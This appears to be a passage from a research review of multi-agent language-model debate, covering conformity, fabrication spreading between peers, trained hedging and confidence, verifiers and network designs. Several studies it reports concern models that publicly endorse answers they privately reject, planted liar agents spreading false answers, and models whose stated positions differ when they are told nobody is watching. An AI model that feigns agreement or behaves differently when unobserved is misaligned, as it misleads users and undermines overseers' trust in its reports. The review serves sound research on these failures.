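Asking again without the peers present works less well as a test for language models, which usually retain nothing from a conversation except the text they are given. If researchers delete the peers' messages, the model will tend to repeat its first answer, even if the messages had persuaded it. The test also needs a comparison with models that never saw any peers' answers. Hao and colleagues found that 55 percent of the answers that changed after models saw their peers' answers also changed when the models reconsidered alone.

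Recent studies therefore show models each other's messages but also ask them to answer in private. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, gave teams of models tasks such as choosing between two job candidates, with the evidence split among the members. In each round, a model gave a public answer and, in a separate request, an answer that it was told nobody would see. The researchers separated the requests because a model that has just answered in public tends to stay consistent with that answer in private. Qian's design collected everything in one reply, so it could have that problem.

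In one experiment, Mansuri and colleagues replaced four models' public answers with their private ones. This improved the results of discussion only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private, so their agreement was apparently sincere, at least while they could see their peers' messages.

The researchers also worked out why the distinction matters to a group. Let c be the chance that a model whose private answer differs from the majority's states the majority's answer anyway. Let a be the chance that it then adopts that answer in private too, and γ the net rate at which open disagreement moves models toward the truth. In their model, discussion can reverse a wrong majority only if c is below

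γ/(γ + a).

When γ is 0.2, the limit is 0.67 if a is 0.1 and 0.25 if a is 0.6. A group can therefore recover from a good deal of insincere agreement, as long as the models privately keep their own answers.

Huang and colleagues found that persistent liars spread false answers through groups of ten, but saw little sign of models endorsing a false answer in public while still giving the true one in private. With three liars present, honest copies gave the false answer in private after 51.6 percent of turns and endorsed it in public in 19.7 percent. Copies that still gave the true answer in private endorsed the false one in public in 2.3 percent of their turns.

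The private question had asked for an answer based on both the discussion and the model's own knowledge, so a copy that gave a false answer might have been reporting what the group thought. The researchers therefore asked the copies again, this time for their own answers, and 86.4 percent of the false answers stayed false. When the researchers asked what the group had concluded, some copies named the false answer while giving the true one as their own. The copies could evidently tell the two questions apart, and most of those that gave the false answer seem to have accepted it.

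The opposite pattern appeared when disagreement was socially risky. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of models discuss decisions such as whether to submit a paper, then compared their public positions with ones given off the record. The public and private positions differed about 3 percent of the time in ordinary conditions and about 40 percent when one model's role made it risky to disagree with the other. In those riskier conditions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's positions differed in more than 90 percent of cases and Claude Opus 4.6's in 9 percent. Some of the private replies cited risks to the character's career.

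These decisions had no correct answer either, and a model playing a junior researcher may give the private replies such a person would give. Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues do not treat the private replies as the models' real beliefs, and Mansuri and colleagues are equally cautious about theirs. Still, the results suggest that models more often yield sincerely on questions of fact and insincerely when a prompt gives them something to lose.

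None of these tests covers a model that had no answer to begin with. Such a model has no earlier belief to hide, but it can still present a guess as knowledge, for example by repeating a peer's invented birthday in public while saying "I don't know" in private.

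## Ways of showing peer answers that reduce fabrication

The harm in the earlier experiments could come from seeing other models' answers at all, or from how the researchers presented them. A system can avoid both problems by collecting each model's answer separately, counting how many agree, and abstaining if too few do. Showing models each other's answers usually takes more computation than this independent vote, so it is worth doing only if it produces better results.

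Suppose three models answer the same 50 of 100 birthday questions correctly and invent dates for the other 50. On five of those 50, two models give the same date by chance. A vote that requires two matching answers then produces 50 right answers, 5 wrong ones and 45 abstentions. If the models are first shown each other's answers and then give the same invented date on 25 questions, the same vote produces 25 wrong answers.

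The vote ignores a right answer that only one model has. Showing the models each other's answers could help the others adopt it if doing so gave them new information, such as a search result or a reliable sign of which model knows the answer. New information made the clearest difference in earlier experiments, as when RAND added a fact to its feedback or Yu's team sent every agent a correction. Other arrangements only make a model more or less likely to change its answer, which tends to block good corrections along with bad ones.

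### Peer answers compared with unrelated text

Bertalanič and Fortuna compared debate among ten copies of a small model with revising alone. They also ran a control that helps show whether seeing peer answers is itself harmful. In the control, the copies read reasoning about unrelated problems, which lengthened the prompt but gave them no answer to copy. The table shows the accuracy of the group's final vote.

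| Model and test | Revised alone | Read unrelated reasoning | Read peers' reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic | 61.0% | 63.2% | 58.8% |
| Ministral-3-8B, arithmetic | 48.3% | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 41.0% | 40.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, exam questions | 66.7% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Ministral-3-8B, exam questions | 65.3% | 65.3% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, exam questions | 47.7% | 43.7% | 45.0% |

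Accuracy was lowest in five of the six rows when models read their peers' reasoning. Ministral's arithmetic accuracy fell 17 points when it read any extra text, and another 11 when the text was about the same problem. Some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, since every row but the first is based on 100 questions.

On arithmetic, copies of Qwen adopted the most common peer answer almost as often when they saw two peers (69.4 percent of the time) as when they saw nine (73.4 percent). Debate never beat revising alone with either number of peers. Simply showing copies of one small model each other's answers therefore seems either to fail to improve accuracy or to reduce it.

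### Training models to hedge for one another

Eisenstein, Aghajani and colleagues (2025), in *Don't lie to your friends*, trained models in a game where misleading a peer hurts every player. The players are three copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B, one asker and two helpers. The asker receives a question but can't search, so it can pass the question to the helpers. One helper can search Wikipedia and the other PubMed, a database of medical research. Each helper searches or relies on memory, then marks its reply as an answer or a hedge. The asker reads both replies and gives the final answer.

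In one example, two helpers were asked where the iron for the Eiffel Tower came from. One searched and correctly answered "Forges de Pompey". The other had no useful tool and made up an Australian origin, but hedged. The hedge signaled that the answer was unreliable, and the asker chose the first reply.

All three copies share one reward, the accuracy of the final answer minus a small penalty for each search. The reward has no term for honesty, but if a helper presents a guess as an answer, the asker may choose it, and a wrong choice lowers the reward for all three.

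To see why hedging pays, suppose that the helper with the right tool finds the correct answer 80 percent of the time when it searches, and the helper with the wrong tool 35 percent. Either is right 30 percent of the time if it guesses. A helper that searches marks its reply as an answer, and one that guesses marks it as a hedge. The asker prefers an answer to a hedge and tosses a coin between two replies of the same kind. The group is then right this often:

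| | Wrong-tool helper answers | Wrong-tool helper hedges |
|---|---|---|
| **Right-tool helper answers** | 57.5% | 80% |
| **Right-tool helper hedges** | 35% | 30% |

If the helper with the better tool answers, the other does best by hedging, because a confident reply from it would compete with a better one. Eisenstein and colleagues prove that this is the only stable outcome when one tool is clearly better than the other and useful enough to justify searching. When both tools are useful and almost equally good, there is a second stable outcome in which the better helper hedges and the worse one answers, so a hedge no longer identifies the weaker reply.

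For each training question, the researchers ran the game 32 times and found the sequence of moves with the highest average reward. They then trained the model on the best run that followed that sequence. Averaging made the model less likely to learn from a lucky guess.

They tested the trained model with one search tool and no peers. Before training, it searched on at least 97 percent of questions. Afterward, it searched on 10 to 48 percent, depending on the tool and the test. With the Wikipedia tool, its F1 score on medical questions rose from 0.42 to 0.54 because irrelevant search results misled it less often. On a set of questions about obscure people and places, its score fell from 0.52 to 0.43, probably because it searched too rarely.

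The model also got better at hedging on questions it could not answer from memory, although the improvement was small on tests outside its training. Training it directly on which of its answers were right worked slightly better. So a model doesn't need peers to learn to judge what it knows, but this one learned some of that from the game without anyone labeling which replies deserved a hedge. The game still required questions with known answers.

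In another version of the game, the asker could see which tool each helper had. The helpers then learned to hedge much less accurately, because the asker could choose the reply from the helper with the right tool and ignore the hedges. Hiding a peer's identity can therefore make its confidence more informative.

The game gives the asker new information through search results and informative hedges. It is relevant to fabrication because a model that labels a guess as a guess is not fabricating. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how well the model's hedging tracked its accuracy, but did not count the fabrications that remained.

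### Training models to state and use confidence

Zhu and colleagues also trained models to give their peers a useful signal, in this case a confidence score from 0 to 10. Part of the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what turned out to be true. If a model has a 60 percent chance of being right and states 90 percent confidence, this part averages

0.6 × ln(0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.1) = −0.98.

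If it states 60 percent, its average reward is −0.67, so an honest score earns more. The model also earns reward for answering correctly, which teaches it when to follow a confident peer.

Accurate confidence removes the balance in Choi's model of debate, where a belief of 2/5 in the right answer stayed the same after a copy read two right answers and three wrong ones. If the right answers count for 0.8 each and the wrong ones for 0.5, the belief becomes

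(2 + 1.6)/(5 + 3.1) = 0.44.

Zhu and colleagues prove that belief in the right answer rises on average whenever more confident answers are more often right. The table gives average accuracy on their six sets of questions.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| Independent vote | 74.3% | 68.5% |
| Debate with varied first answers | 74.9% | 69.5% |
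| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5% | 70.9% |
| Debate with both | 76.0% | 70.8% |

Trained confidence beat the vote by 1.2 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. The gains were larger on the two tests left out of training, at 2.3 and 5.6 points, so the models had not just memorized the training questions. Part of the improvement may come from the extra training itself, since the vote apparently used untrained models. A version trained to choose the right answer without a reward for accurate confidence did worse by about two points for Qwen and one for Llama.

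To vary the first answers, the researchers drew ten and chose the five that differed most from one another. For Qwen, this raised the share of questions with at least one correct starting answer from 79 to 91 percent. Final accuracy rose much less, so the models often failed to recognize a right answer they were shown. Zhao and colleagues had similar results with groups of slightly altered copies of a model that complemented one another. Accuracy rose from 50 to 63 percent on 60 moral questions but changed by one point or less on three math and science tests.

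A peer's past accuracy could also be a useful signal, and using it requires no training. Batra and colleagues described a peer as either a professor or a member of the public, with a strong, poor or unknown track record. The track record influenced all three models more than the title did, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a peer with no description. Because the records were fictional, the experiment shows that models would use such information, but not that it would make them more accurate.

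None of these debates let a model abstain. Accurate confidence scores would make abstention easy to add, because a system could withhold any answer that scored below a chosen threshold.

### A verifier that can only withhold

With most ways of sharing answers, a model that reads a wrong answer can adopt it. The verifier that Madhusudhan and colleagues tested on images can only approve or withhold an answer, so it cannot spread a fabricated answer to a model that had none. They also tested it on long documents, making some questions unanswerable through changes such as hiding pages or altering figures. The table, calculated from the published rates, gives outcomes per 100 questions of each kind.

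| System | Correct, answerable | Wrong, answerable | Abstained, answerable | Wrong, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone | 67 | 31 | 2 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with verifier | 46 | 11 | 42 | 15 |
| GPT-5 alone | 63 | 37 | <1 | 98 |
| GPT-5 with verifier | 56 | 24 | 21 | 31 |

(Some rows do not add up to 100 because of rounding.)

On answerable questions, Claude's verifier removed about as many right answers as wrong ones. GPT-5's did better, removing 13 wrong answers and 7 right ones. On unanswerable questions, both verifiers prevented nearly 70 fabrications per 100.

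Discussion weakened this protection. In another version, the verifier could ask the other model for changes, for up to three rounds. With GPT-5, right answers rose from 56 to 60 per 100, but wrong answers to unanswerable questions rose from 31 to 51. The verifier may have accepted revised answers that still had no support.

The verifier is a copy of the first model and sees the same document, so it adds no new facts. It mainly makes the system more likely to abstain, which a prompt can also do. When the researchers told a single copy of Claude to consider whether it had enough evidence before answering, it got 46 percent of the answerable document questions right and abstained on 83 percent of the unanswerable ones. The model and verifier together also got 46 percent right, and abstained on 85 percent. On a combined score that also counts wrong answers to answerable questions, the pair did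 better on documents and the single copy did better on images.

### How much a model trusts its own answer

Instead of changing what models say to each other, a system can limit how far they move. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, had groups of seven agents judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Each agent gave a verdict and a confidence score. A formula then combined these with the verdicts of the agents connected to it:

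score = [αpy + (1 − α) × sum of peers' py] ÷ [αp + (1 − α) × sum of peers' p],

where y is 1 for "false" and 0 for "true", p is confidence, and α is the weight on the agent's own verdict. A score of at least 0.5 means "false".

When α is 0.75, an agent's own verdict counts as much as the verdicts of three equally confident peers combined. An agent with six equally confident peers then changes its verdict only if at least five of them disagree with it. When α is 0.5, four are enough. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in three networks. In the star network, one central agent decides for the group after reading the other six agents' answers.

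| Weight on own verdict (α) | Star | Ring, two neighbors each | Everyone connected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 70% | 74% |
| 0.25 | 75% | 73% | 77% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 75% | 82% |
| 0.75 | 82% | 79% | 85% |
| 1 | 77% | 78% | 80% |

A weight of 0.75 worked best in all three networks, and usually also for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since Han and colleagues report only that the standard errors were below nine points. GPT-4o alone was right 70 percent of the time, but the study did not include a vote among seven independent agents. The bottom row cannot replace that comparison, because in the two networks without a center, agents read their neighbors' reports before giving new verdicts, even when the formula ignored those reports.

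More connections between agents raised average accuracy and brought faster agreement, but also led to more wrong verdicts with high confidence, especially when agents put little weight on their own view. A fully connected group also amplified errors more than a ring did in the networks that Jamshidi attacked.

A different weakness of the star is that its result depends heavily on the central agent. A GPT-4o central agent agreed with 88 percent of verdicts from other GPT-4o agents and 76 percent of those from Llama agents, although both kinds were about equally accurate. A central agent that favors agents running the same model is more likely to accept errors it shares with them.

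The weight α affects how readily agents change their answers but gives them no evidence about the claim. Agents also had to answer "true" or "false", so the study measured error rather than fabrication or abstention.

### Choosing which peers to show

*CONCAT* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits which models exchange answers. The models first answer separately, and the system groups those that gave the same answer. The most confident model in each group becomes its leader, and only leaders read each other's answers. The system also removes the links predicted to help least. A model then reads all the answers and writes the final one.

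This could limit fabrication. If three copies invent the same date, the other leaders see it once instead of three times, so they can't treat repetition as confirmation. But the model that writes the final answer still sees all three.

Ma and colleagues tried to predict which links would help by looking for peers that were confident and disagreed with the reader. This signal identified exchanges that corrected a wrong answer with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.86. Much of this performance may come from disagreement alone, because a peer with the same wrong answer cannot correct it. The test also grouped harmful exchanges with neutral ones, so it does not show that the signal separates good corrections from bad ones, a distinction Hu found very difficult.

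The table gives average accuracy on general knowledge, math and programming, with average running time in seconds.

| Model | Independent vote | Debate | CONCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 62.7% (25) | 65.4% (94) | 65.0% (42) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.1% (30) | 85.3% (60) | 86.0% (30) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 87.0% (91) | 86.5% (170) | 85.8% (99) |

CONCAT took roughly half as long as debate and was about as accurate. Compared with the vote, it was better for the two smaller models and worse for the largest. Removing links at random lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by only 0.2 points, so most of the benefit comes from less communication, not from choosing the right peers.

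### Rules for changing an answer

Some systems tell models when they may change their answers. A prompt in *HCP-MAD* (2026) allows a change only if the model finds a specific error in its own reasoning, and tells it to keep its answer if unsure. A similar rule from Hussain and Nielbo protected some right answers but blocked about twice as many corrections.

*Group Perspective Matters* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to work through the key steps again before reading its peers' answers. But those answers are already in the same prompt, so they can influence the model from the first word it writes. Batra and colleagues tested for this by making models answer immediately after reading their peers' answers, before writing any reasoning. Among answers that changed during debate, 49 to 65 percent had already changed at that point, compared with 13 to 35 percent when models only reconsidered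 their own answers.

A separate request that leaves out the peers' answers avoids this problem. When a debate needs a wider vote, *HCP-MAD* adds observers that answer the question without seeing the discussion.
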